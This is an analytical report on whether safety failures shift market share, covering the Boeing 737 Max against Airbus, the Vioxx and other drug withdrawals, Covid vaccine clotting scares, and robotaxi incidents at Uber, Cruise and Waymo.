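The grounding explains the first fall in deliveries. Boeing delivered 256 Max jets in 2018, 57 in 2019 and 27 in 2020, when the pandemic had also removed most of the demand for new jets. In 2024, Boeing slowed its own factory to deal with quality problems, and a strike then stopped work for about seven weeks. It delivered only 260 Max jets that year, or about 22 a month, far below the FAA's production cap of 38 a month, which is often blamed for the fall. The cap probably mattered more in 2025. Boeing (2026) reported delivering 447 737s that year, close to the 456 that the cap would allow over a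 full year. In October 2025, Boeing (2025) said that the FAA had agreed to 42 a month. A year later, Catchpole named wing production as a constraint.

Airbus also had supply problems. Engine shortages left it with finished jets that it could not deliver, and in December 2025 it cut its delivery target for the year from about 820 to 790 after finding an industrial quality problem. Boeing delivered more jets than Airbus in the first quarter of 2026, by 143 to 114, but Airbus led by 507 to 381 from April to October. These swings are probably weak evidence of how airlines rated the two makers' safety, since airlines order most jets years before they receive them.

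### What airlines did when they had a choice

Cancellations look like better evidence of airlines' opinions, and in 2019 a few were clearly about safety. Boeing took 47 new Max orders that year and lost 183. The Indonesian airline Garuda asked to cancel 49, saying its passengers no longer trusted the jet. The Saudi airline Flyadeal dropped a provisional deal for up to 50 and chose Airbus.

The larger losses of 2020 are harder to interpret. Contracts commonly let an airline cancel without penalty when a jet is about a year late. For the first Max jets delayed by the grounding, that right began in March 2020, just as the pandemic sharply reduced air travel. Airlines that wanted fewer jets of any kind could cancel Boeing orders at a lower cost than Airbus orders, because Airbus's jets were not a year late.

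Other airlines stayed with Boeing because switching was slow and expensive. Airbus had 7,577 unfilled orders at the end of 2018, according to Aviation Today. At that year's delivery rate, filling them would have taken more than nine years. An airline that left Boeing might have had to wait most of a decade for an Airbus, unless it could lease one or take over another customer's place in the queue. It would also have had to retrain its pilots and stock different spare parts.

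New orders are more revealing, since an airline that distrusts a manufacturer can decline to buy more. In June 2019, with the Max still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 of them. Ethiopian Airlines, which had lost a Max and everyone on it, ordered 20 more in 2023. Alaska Airlines announced an order for 105 Max 10s two years after the door plug failure. Boeing may have kept some of these customers by offering low prices.

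Buying the Max after 2020 was not necessarily careless. Regulators had spent 20 months examining the fault, and Boeing had changed the software to compare readings from two sensors. An airline could reasonably decide that the repaired jet was safe and still think less of Boeing.

Politics also influenced orders. Boeing's strong order total in 2025 included large purchases that governments had promoted alongside trade talks. Qatar Airways, for example, placed a firm order for 160 wide-body jets during a visit by President Trump. The Max made up only about half of Boeing's net orders that year. The total is therefore weak evidence that airlines had forgiven Boeing for the Max. Political tension had hurt Boeing in 2022, when Chinese airlines ordered almost 300 Airbus jets.

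### How much of Airbus's gain came from safety?

The Max competes most directly with the A320neo family, so comparing their orders gives the best estimate of the crashes' effect on sales. Up to the end of 2018, the Max had won about 44 percent of the two families' combined net orders. In 2019 and 2020, it had a net loss of 665 orders, while the A320neo family had a net gain of 915. From 2021 to October 2026, the Max's share was about 39 percent.

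If Boeing had kept its earlier share after 2020, it would have won about 450 more Max orders, roughly one year's output of 737s at the 2025 rate. Including 2019 and 2020 raises the shortfall to about 1,200, but that figure also includes the effects of the pandemic and of customers' right to cancel for free. Safety concerns are one possible reason for either shortfall, and another is that Airbus had a product Boeing could not match.

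That product is the A321neo, the largest jet in the A320neo family. It accounted for about 94 percent of the family's net orders from 2019 to October 2026. The standard A320neo, which is close in size to Boeing's Max 8, gained fewer than 400 net orders over that period, while the Max as a whole gained about 2,500. If airlines had mainly been leaving the Max over safety, the A320neo should have won many more orders. The comparison is imperfect because some customers changed existing A320neo orders to the larger jet, and an airline leaving Boeing over safety could also have chosen the A321neo.

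The A321neo was already popular before the crashes, with 57 percent of its family's net orders in 2017. It can fly about 4,000 nautical miles, compared with 3,100 for the similarly sized Max 10, and Airbus launched a version with even longer range in June 2019, three months after the Max was grounded. Airlines began receiving A321neos in 2017, and Airbus had delivered about 2,300 by the time Boeing obtained approval for the Max 10 in October 2026 (Boeing, 2026).

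Some of this lead-time advantage came from Boeing's safety failures. After the Max crashes, Congress tightened the rules for approving new aircraft, and the FAA examined Boeing's designs more closely. Without the crashes, the Max 10 would probably have arrived years earlier. Airlines that bought the A321neo because they could get it sooner were responding to this regulatory delay rather than choosing Airbus as the safer maker.

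Customers who avoided Boeing because of safety concerns therefore seem to account for a small part of Airbus's gain. Those concerns led to a few cancellations in 2019 and may explain some of the five-point fall in the Max's share of orders after 2020. The grounding, Boeing's production problems and the A321neo explain more of Airbus's gain.

### What investors expected in 2024

Cró and colleagues ran an event study of eight Boeing incidents in the first half of 2024, none of them fatal, from the door plug failure in January to a loss of cabin pressure on a Korean Air jet in June. Boeing's shares fell abnormally around these dates, while those of Airbus and the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer rose. Cró and colleagues infer that investors expected customers to switch to Boeing's rivals, and saw the problem as Boeing's rather than the industry's.

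The share prices of the 55 airlines in the study did not react significantly on average, but they fell at airlines with mostly Boeing fleets, at low-cost carriers and at airlines with poor safety records. An airline that flies only one type of jet has no other aircraft to use if that type fails.

The eight events are too close together to count as separate tests. Three fell on consecutive trading days (7, 8 and 11 March), and the study measured returns over at least three days, so it counted some price movements more than once. Another event, a Southwest jet's uncontrolled rolling motion on 25 May, did not become widely known until June, so the May share price could hardly have reflected it.

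A rise in Airbus's share price may also have little to do with airlines' views on safety. Investors may have expected the FAA to slow Boeing's factories, which would let Airbus charge more for the jets it had. Cró and colleagues cite Ryanair as an example of the damage, since the incidents delayed 30 percent of the jets it had ordered and forced it to plan fewer flights. But Ryanair still wanted the jets, and Boeing could not deliver them on time.

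### Do passengers avoid the aircraft?

Passengers could pressure manufacturers indirectly by avoiding airlines that use their jets. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that an airline lost about 1 percent of its share value on average after a serious accident. They found little evidence that passengers avoided the airline before the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, and somewhat stronger evidence afterwards, when airlines could compete on fares and routes.

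After an engine failure brought down another DC-10 in Sioux City in 1989, Barnett and two other colleagues found that travellers did avoid the model at first, but that the effect soon faded.

The Max alarmed many passengers. In a survey Boeing commissioned in 2019, about 40 percent of regular flyers said they would be unwilling to fly on it. After the door plug failure, the travel site Kayak reported a fifteenfold rise in the use of its aircraft filter to exclude the Max from searches. Neither figure measures how many people paid more or changed their plans to avoid the jet. Most people choose flights by price and schedule, and an airline can substitute a different aircraft after they have booked.

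## Did dangerous drugs cost their makers the market?

Unlike an aircraft maker, a drug company can lose all of a product's sales in a day. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and doctors choose among them. If the FDA comes to consider a drug too dangerous, it asks the company to withdraw it. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2005) reports that companies had agreed to every such request except one, in 1976.

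A withdrawn drug's lost sales are therefore not evidence of what doctors and patients wanted. It is more useful to ask where the patients went and whether doctors kept prescribing the company's other drugs. Patients may switch to a rival drug, or they may become afraid of all similar drugs and stop treatment. A spillover is the effect, good or bad, of one firm's failure on its rivals' sales or reputation. In this section, market share mostly means a drug's share of prescriptions or sales in its class, or a vaccine's share of doses.

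### Where the Vioxx patients went

In 1999, Merck introduced the painkiller Vioxx, a COX-2 inhibitor. These drugs work about as well as ibuprofen and other older anti-inflammatories but are easier on the stomach. The only other COX-2 inhibitors on the American market were Celebrex and Bextra, both sold by Pfizer. On 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx because tests showed that long use raised the risk of heart attacks. A trial in 2000 had already found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with the older drug naproxen, but scientists had explained the difference by supposing that naproxen protected the heart.

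Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, tracked prescriptions paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. Their data covered 48 states and Washington, DC, quarterly from 2001 to 2005. They estimated how much prescriptions for each type of drug changed after the withdrawal, adjusting for season, differences between states and existing trends. The main analysis stops in March 2005 because Pfizer withdrew Bextra the following month.

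| Drug or group | Change in prescriptions after the Vioxx withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Celebrex | +16% |
| Bextra | −52% |
| Older anti-inflammatories, such as ibuprofen | +9% |
| Painkillers that do not reduce inflammation | +16% |

Celebrex and Bextra shared a maker and worked the same way as Vioxx, yet Celebrex gained patients while Bextra lost half its prescriptions. Bextra's loss was probably not all spillover from Vioxx, since the FDA gave Bextra its strongest type of warning in December 2004, partly because of severe skin reactions. Celebrex's gain didn't last. In April 2005 the FDA ordered the same type of warning for Celebrex, about heart risks, and its prescriptions fell by nearly 19 percent.

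Collins and colleagues also used a national survey that follows the same people over two years. Of 206 people who took Vioxx in 2004, only 12 percent took any COX-2 drug in 2005. Of 288 who took it in 2002, 43 percent took a COX-2 drug in 2003, but most of them were still on Vioxx, and only about 8 percent of the 288 had moved entirely to Celebrex or Bextra. Vioxx patients were therefore somewhat more likely to switch to another COX-2 drug after the withdrawal than in a normal year, but few did in either case.

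Many patients went back to older drugs. Medicaid paid for 4.4 million fewer COX-2 prescriptions in 2005 than in 2004, and for 2.7 million more of the other painkillers. About four-fifths of the extra anti-inflammatory prescriptions were for generic drugs, which many companies make, so no single rival took over Merck's market. After adjusting for earlier trends, Collins and colleagues attribute more of the increase to branded versions. The gap of 1.7 million prescriptions suggests that some patients stopped treatment. Collins and colleagues thought that some patients had overreacted, and that stopping could have harmed people who needed the drugs.

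### When a withdrawal hurts the rivals too

Cawley and Rizzo set out the condition for rivals to gain from a withdrawal:

patients who switch from the withdrawn drug > extra patients who quit the rival drugs + new patients who never start

Suppose a withdrawn drug had 100 patients and half of them switch to its rivals. If the news also leads 20 of the rivals' own patients to quit and 15 new patients to stay away, the rivals end up with 15 more patients than they would otherwise have had. If the withdrawn drug had only 10 patients, the rivals would gain just 5 from it, and the same news would leave them with 30 fewer.

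The obesity treatment fen-phen combined phentermine with fenfluramine, which Wyeth sold as Pondimin. In September 1997 Wyeth withdrew Pondimin and a related drug, Redux, because they could cause fatal damage to heart valves. Together they had 47 percent of the market for obesity drugs, so their withdrawal met the first requirement for competitors to gain, a large number of patients looking for a new drug. Cawley and Rizzo first reported that the remaining drugs gained users overall, even though more of their patients quit. In a 2006 revision, which covered six classes of drugs and adjusted for the general growth in prescriptions, they found the opposite. The odds that an adult was taking one of the remaining obesity drugs were a third lower in 1998 than in 1996, and 56 percent lower by 2000.

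One reason may be that patients gave up on weight-loss drugs. In the survey Cawley and Rizzo used, 18 of the 19 people who took Pondimin or Redux in 1997 did not switch to another obesity drug. Phentermine stayed on sale, but it had been half of the fen-phen combination, so it lost sales when patients stopped taking both drugs.

Among the other five classes, use of rival drugs fell after withdrawals of drugs for pain, high blood pressure and irritable bowel syndrome, though only briefly for the last. It rose after withdrawals of heartburn and cholesterol drugs, but it had already been rising. The published version, *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (2008), found stronger evidence of harm to rivals than of gains.

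The result for pain drugs may have little to do with safety. The withdrawn painkiller, Duract, had just 1.2 percent of its market in 1998, and use of the other anti-inflammatories fell most in the second and third years after the withdrawal. Celebrex and Vioxx, which aren't on Cawley and Rizzo's list of rivals, went on sale in 1999 and probably took many of the patients those drugs lost.

Zhang's 2006 dissertation, *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure*, used monthly sales and found a clearer pattern. Rivals gained sales after the two largest withdrawals, of the diabetes drug Rezulin in 2000 and the cholesterol drug Baycol in 2001, but lost sales after three smaller ones, including Duract's. Zhang argued that a small drug leaves few patients for rivals to win, so they lose more sales to alarm over the withdrawal than they gain. But by Zhang's figures, Baycol and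 Duract each had about 3 percent of their class, so market share alone doesn't explain why rivals gained after one withdrawal and lost after the other.

A better explanation for Baycol may be that the danger was clearly specific to that drug. Reports of severe side effects were at least ten times as common with Baycol as with other drugs of its type, so doctors had a good reason to move patients to a rival. Cawley and Rizzo expected rival drugs to do better when doctors and patients think those drugs don't share the danger. Vioxx's danger, by contrast, might have come from the way all three COX-2 drugs worked.

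Rivals must also decide whether to pursue a recalled drug's patients. Bala, Bhardwaj and Chintagunta (2017), in *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls*, modelled a company that sells drugs in two categories and may have to defend one of them before it knows whether a competitor will recall a drug. If promoting both drugs together saves money, the company should raise or cut its sales effort on both after the recall, depending on how many doctors would prescribe drugs in the affected category without any marketing. If promoting one drug interferes with promoting the other, the company may do best to stop promoting one. The model gives a reason for a company not to pursue a rival's patients, but it doesn't measure how often companies make that choice.

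### When the drug stays on sale

When the FDA adds a warning to a drug's label but leaves the drug on the market, doctors can choose whether to keep prescribing it. Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2018), in *Market Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events*, studied such label changes using sales of all drugs in the United States and Britain. Demand for a drug fell by an average of 16.9 percent within two years of a label change, ranging from 15.6 percent for the mildest changes to 36.3 percent for the most severe. After allowing for patients who moved to other drugs and for rivals' reactions, Higgins and colleagues estimated an overall fall of 4.7 percent, which suggests that more than two-thirds of the lost demand went to substitutes.

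This is stronger evidence that safety news drives away a drug's customers than any withdrawal provides. But some of the loss may come from reduced marketing. Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug, So Does the Stock* quotes research on companies whose drugs were the subject of FDA safety advisories. Their shares fell 11 percent on average within five days, and they cut their promotion to doctors significantly over the next six months.

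The diabetes drug Avandia shows how much a drug's sales can fall when a close substitute is available. In 2007, researchers at the Cleveland Clinic linked Avandia to heart attacks. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, kept selling it, but doctors could prescribe a similar drug, Actos, instead. Avandia's worldwide sales fell from about $3 billion in 2006 to about $1.2 billion in 2009, before the FDA severely restricted its use. The FDA had strengthened the drug's warnings in 2007, so doctors were reacting to official advice as well as to the research. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions after a new review of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks.

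### Did the company's other drugs suffer?

If doctors trusted a company less after a withdrawal, they might prescribe fewer of its other drugs. Share prices alone can't show whether they did. Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda (2002), in *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors*, found significant losses for shareholders both when reports of harm appeared and when the company withdrew the drug. The losses were smaller if the drug had substitutes, perhaps because such a drug had earned less profit.

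The evidence on rivals' share prices is mixed. Cawley and Rizzo report that competitors' share prices rose in Ahmed and colleagues' study of withdrawals from 1966 to 1998. They also cite earlier work on withdrawals between 1974 and 1982, in which competitors' share prices fell by about 1 percent. Share prices can fall even when investors don't expect patients to leave. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied announcements made shortly before the United States tightened its drug laws in 1962. Share prices fell across the industry, but sales of other drugs did not, and European companies with little American business were unaffected. That pattern suggests investors feared stricter American regulation.

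Zhang examined whether withdrawing a drug hurt sales of the company's other drugs. Baycol had brought in about 11 percent of Bayer's drug revenue, and after its withdrawal Zhang's model showed a negative effect on sales of six of Bayer's nine other leading drugs. The model showed no such effect at the companies that withdrew Rezulin and three smaller drugs.

Even the Bayer result is doubtful. Total sales of its other drugs did not change significantly. In the same model, Bayer's marketing became more effective after the withdrawal, which offset at least part of the negative effects. The largest estimated loss was for the antibiotic Cipro, which Americans had rushed to buy during the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, two months after Bayer withdrew Baycol. Cipro's sales in that period are therefore a poor measure of doctors' trust in Bayer.

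Zhang used the Bayer result to estimate what Vioxx would cost Merck. Assuming that Merck's other drugs would lose 13 percent of their sales for five years, Zhang put the lost profit at about $2 billion. No such loss is visible in Merck's accounts. Merck's total sales fell from $22.9 billion in 2004 to $22.0 billion in 2005, but Vioxx had contributed about $1.5 billion of the 2004 figure, so sales of everything else rose slightly. They might have risen more without the scandal, but doctors clearly kept prescribing Merck's other drugs.

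Investors had still taken $26 billion off Merck's value. Zhang estimated that the lost profits from Vioxx were worth $4.5 billion, and cited analysts who expected lawsuits to cost anywhere from $3 billion to $38 billion. Investors must have expected a large reputational penalty or some other cost if they accepted the lowest lawsuit estimate, but not if they accepted the highest. In 2007 Merck agreed to settle most of the American claims for $4.85 billion, but investors in 2004 could not have known that.

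### What being first is worth

Order-of-entry studies estimate how much a firm gains by entering a market early by comparing the shares of the first, second and later brands. In a 1986 study of everyday consumer goods, Glen Urban and three colleagues found that the second brand could expect about 71 percent of the first brand's share, and the third about 58 percent, after adjusting for advertising and for how well buyers liked each product. In a three-brand market, those ratios give shares of 44, 31 and 25 percent.

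The advantage of being first seems to be smaller for drugs. In 2014 the consulting firm McKinsey analyzed almost 500 drug launches and found that the first drug in a class had an average market share advantage of about six percentage points after ten years. That is worth a lot in a market of several billion dollars, but good rivals often overcome it.

Such averages can also overstate the benefit of speed if they leave out withdrawn drugs. Rezulin was the first drug of its type and had no direct competitor for about two years. Its sales reached $625 million in 1999, but it could cause fatal liver damage. By then two rivals had arrived, one of them Avandia, and the FDA raised the possibility of removing Rezulin because doctors now had these safer alternatives. Its maker withdrew it in March 2000.

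Faster review may also make later safety problems more likely. Higgins and colleagues report that drugs that went through the FDA's faster review programmes were more likely to need serious label changes. The faster reviews may not be the cause, since the FDA reserves them mainly for drugs for serious illnesses, and doctors may accept more risk from those drugs anyway.

Zantac is the best-known example of a later drug outselling an earlier one. SmithKline introduced the ulcer drug Tagamet in the United States in 1977, and Glaxo followed with Zantac in 1983. Zantac cost more, yet it overtook Tagamet within about five years. Glaxo told doctors that Zantac had fewer side effects. This was partly true, because Tagamet interferes with the breakdown of several other medicines, including the blood thinner warfarin. The interference was important mainly for patients who took those medicines.

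Zantac had advantages besides safety. Patients could take it twice a day, while Tagamet was originally taken four times a day. Glaxo also arranged for Hoffmann-La Roche's sales force to help promote it. In a 1995 paper on the American market for ulcer drugs, Ernst Berndt and three colleagues found that marketing, price, product quality and order of entry all affected sales. In later research on the same market, clinical evidence increased a drug's sales, but marketing had a stronger influence. Safety helped Zantac win, but it probably would not have been enough without the marketing and simpler dosing.

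In 2019, tests found a probable carcinogen, NDMA, in ranitidine, the active ingredient in Zantac. The FDA found that NDMA levels could rise over time, especially in warm storage, and in April 2020 it asked companies to withdraw every ranitidine product. Researchers still disagree about whether the drug caused cancer. Glaxo's American patent had expired in 1997, so the withdrawal came long after the company had profited from beating Tagamet. The brand name survived because its new owner, Sanofi, began selling a different heartburn drug as Zantac 360.

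### Why Tylenol recovered

Deaths from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982 cut the brand's market share from 35 percent to 5 percent. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of around $100 million and reintroduced the capsules that November in triple-sealed packages. A year after the deaths, Tylenol's share was back to roughly 30 percent.

Tylenol could recover because an outsider had tampered with a safe medicine. New packaging dealt with the danger, and customers could check the seals themselves. Merck could not have done anything similar for Vioxx, because the risk came from the drug itself.

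Johnson & Johnson also offered $2.50 coupons and discounts for shops to win customers back, so its market share recovered more fully than its profit on each sale. Investors seem to have expected costs for the whole industry. Collins and colleagues cite a study in which other makers of non-prescription drugs also lost value. The FDA soon required tamper-resistant packaging across the industry.

### Did people avoid the riskier Covid-19 vaccines?

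Regulators authorized several Covid-19 vaccines within a few months of one another, and governments gave them out free. In the spring of 2021, doctors linked two of them, from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, to a rare and sometimes fatal combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines did not carry this risk, so worried people had close substitutes once supplies allowed.

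In Europe, governments mostly decided which COVID-19 vaccine people received. More than a dozen countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. The European Union's drug regulator soon concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, but many countries brought it back only for older people, and Denmark dropped it altogether. Britain advised people under 30, and later those under 40, to have a different vaccine. AstraZeneca's share of doses fell among younger people mostly because officials recommended other vaccines for them.

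Public opinion changed too, and it tended to follow what governments did. In YouGov polls that March, most people in France, Germany and Spain, which had all suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine, considered it unsafe. In Britain, which had not, 77 percent considered it safe. About 24.9 million people in Britain had a first dose, and about 24 million had a second. Officials had told people to have the same vaccine twice, and clinics seldom offered another, so the high return rate may not reflect loyalty.

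Governments bought AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The European Commission let its contract expire in June 2021, but it was also suing the company over late deliveries. AstraZeneca had promised to sell the vaccine at cost during the pandemic, so losing the orders had little effect on its profit.

Americans had more freedom to choose. On 13 April 2021, health agencies paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six clotting cases among about 6.8 million recipients. They lifted the pause ten days later. From then until mid-December, any adult could get it, and the agencies did not recommend the other vaccines over it. In a Washington Post-ABC News poll soon after the pause, fewer than one in four unvaccinated adults said they would be willing to take it.

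About 6.8 million people received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the six weeks before the pause, and about 7.3 million more received it between the end of the pause and the end of August, so its weekly use fell by about two-thirds. But the pace of all Covid-19 vaccination in the country fell by more than half over the same period, because the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had their doses. The clotting cases may have reduced Johnson & Johnson's market share much less than the poll suggested. They probably reduced it more than the dose counts suggest, because short supplies had limited the vaccine's use before the pause, and by June states were trying to use up doses before they expired.

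Some people would have avoided Johnson & Johnson's vaccine anyway, since it had prevented fewer infections in trials than Pfizer's or Moderna's. Others preferred it because it took only one dose. In December 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended the other two vaccines over it, and in May 2022 the FDA limited it mainly to adults who could not or would not take the other two.

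## Did the safer robotaxi company win?

Robotaxi passengers can switch suppliers more easily than airlines or patients can. Many have several ride-hailing apps, and no contract or doctor ties them to one company. If a crash frightened them, the company could lose rides within days. In this section, market share means a company's share of all ride-hailing trips, including those with human drivers.

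### Uber's test car

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency but was watching a video on a phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted where she was going. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company kept its self-driving cars off public roads everywhere for about nine months.

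Uber's customers hardly reacted to the crash. They ordered about 5.2 billion rides and food deliveries in 2018, roughly 40 percent more than in 2017. But human drivers provided nearly all of those trips, so customers had little reason to connect the crash with their own safety. In December 2020, Uber gave its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in a deal that included a $400 million investment by Uber, and received Aurora shares in return. The unit had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business.

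### What ended Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, was expanding fast in 2023. That August, California allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet, as InsideEVs reported.

The crash that led to Cruise's suspension happened on 2 October. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

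Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. Officials heard about it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

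Cruise and GM commissioned a 195-page report on the affair from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The lawyers found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but a poor internet connection had probably prevented some regulators from seeing it properly. The staff did not describe the dragging aloud, although many people at Cruise knew about it. The lawyers did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but they blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

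The DMV did not suspend Cruise's permits over the collision alone, since it had known about the collision for three weeks. The effects of the dragging and of Cruise's failure to disclose it are harder to separate, because officials learned of both at once and cited both. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit, but it described how Cruise could get its permits back and let the company continue testing with safety drivers. Two days after the suspension, Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in every other city. It resumed driving in 2024 with people behind the wheel.

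The penalties were small for a company of this size. Cruise paid about $2.1 million to settle with a federal safety regulator, federal prosecutors and California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. News reports put its settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million.

In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market (GM, 2024). Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that building and maintaining such a business took "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports that Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of under $500 million. GM expected to save over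 $1 billion a year.

The losses were real, though a company leaving a business after a scandal has an obvious motive to blame them instead. Losses can also close a robotaxi company that has had no scandal. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture Argo AI in 2022 because they thought profits were too far away.

Cruise was already losing a lot of money before the crash, but GM kept paying while the service was growing. After the suspension, the losses continued and Cruise carried no driverless passengers for 14 months. Waymo grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 to roughly 150,000 in late 2024. GM most likely closed Cruise because of its cost, which the suspension had made much harder to justify. Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging probably made it harder to win back regulators' trust, but nobody can know how long its cars would have stayed off the road if it had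 disclosed it.

Riders had almost no part in this. The public learned about the dragging from the DMV on 24 October. San Francisco's riders lost the service that same day, so they never had a chance to stop using Cruise over it, and riders in other cities had only two days. Even if some had left, the lost fares would have been tiny compared with Cruise's costs.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and frequent critic of the industry, wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that people had once criticized Waymo for expanding more slowly than its rivals, but that its slower pace looked wiser after the rivals' troubles.

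Waymo publishes its crashes and its driverless miles. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. These are the rates that Waymo reports for crashes per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

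The human rates come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. They count crashes regardless of fault. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes because they assume drivers do not report 32 percent of them to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower.

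Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo had about three. That gap is far too large to be luck. A count of three is compatible with a true average of up to about nine, which would still be 85 percent below the human figure. Waymo's advantage is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which made up nearly half of its injury crashes. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48 percent fewer than human drivers would have had.

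Waymo's own researchers produced these estimates, but the company releases the underlying data, and outsiders have now done a similar study. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes its analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable driver would report to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. It had 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 percent more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

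Neither study shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because deaths are too rare to compare even over 271 million miles, as Waymo acknowledges. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes Koopman as saying Waymo would need to drive a billion miles first.

The comparison is also less useful to passengers because Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones, while its passengers would often have taken an Uber or Lyft instead. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crashes. A group called Impact NYC attempted such a comparison for New York and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire cars but more serious ones. Miller disputes the result.

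### Did Waymo's failures cost it riders?

Waymo has had several visible failures. In May 2025, it recalled 1,212 cars after low-speed collisions with gates and chains. That December, it recalled its fleet because cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Such a recall is usually a software update, so the cars can stay in service. The December fix may not have worked. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began examining the fix because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation.

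Several people have died or been seriously injured in crashes involving a Waymo, but in the best-known cases another driver played a large part. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other cars. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

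Waymo had the most trouble with regulators over freeway driving. In May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company stopped freeway rides for more than two months. In early November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market and issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault.

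Waymo's weekly rides before and after these failures were:

| Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls of May and December 2025 | 250,000 (US, April 2025) | Over 500,000 (US, 2026) |
| Freeway halt, May to July 2026 | 330,400 (California, April) | 288,000 (July and August), then 357,000 (September) |
| Freeway ban, November 2026 | 357,000 (California, September) | Not yet published |

The national figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and the industry group NetChoice, and the California figures come from Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The doubling after the 2025 recalls shows that the recalls did not stop Waymo's growth, but Waymo was adding cars and cities so quickly that it could have lost some nervous riders without the loss showing in the total.

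The summer of 2026 gives a better test, because Waymo's rides in California fell by about 13 percent between April and the July–August average. Hubbard links the fall to the freeway halt, which made longer trips slower. Fear of the cars could have contributed, but rides reached a record in September, soon after freeway service began to return, which suggests that the slower trips mattered more. The evidence is not conclusive, because Waymo's service area was also growing and demand varies with the season.

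Waymo's ridership also fell as its safety improved. In the third quarter, it had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, its lowest rate in seven quarters, but carried 3 percent fewer passengers than in the second quarter. Demand may have been weaker than its expansion suggested, since nearly 48 percent of the miles its cars drove in California that quarter were without a passenger, up from 41 percent.

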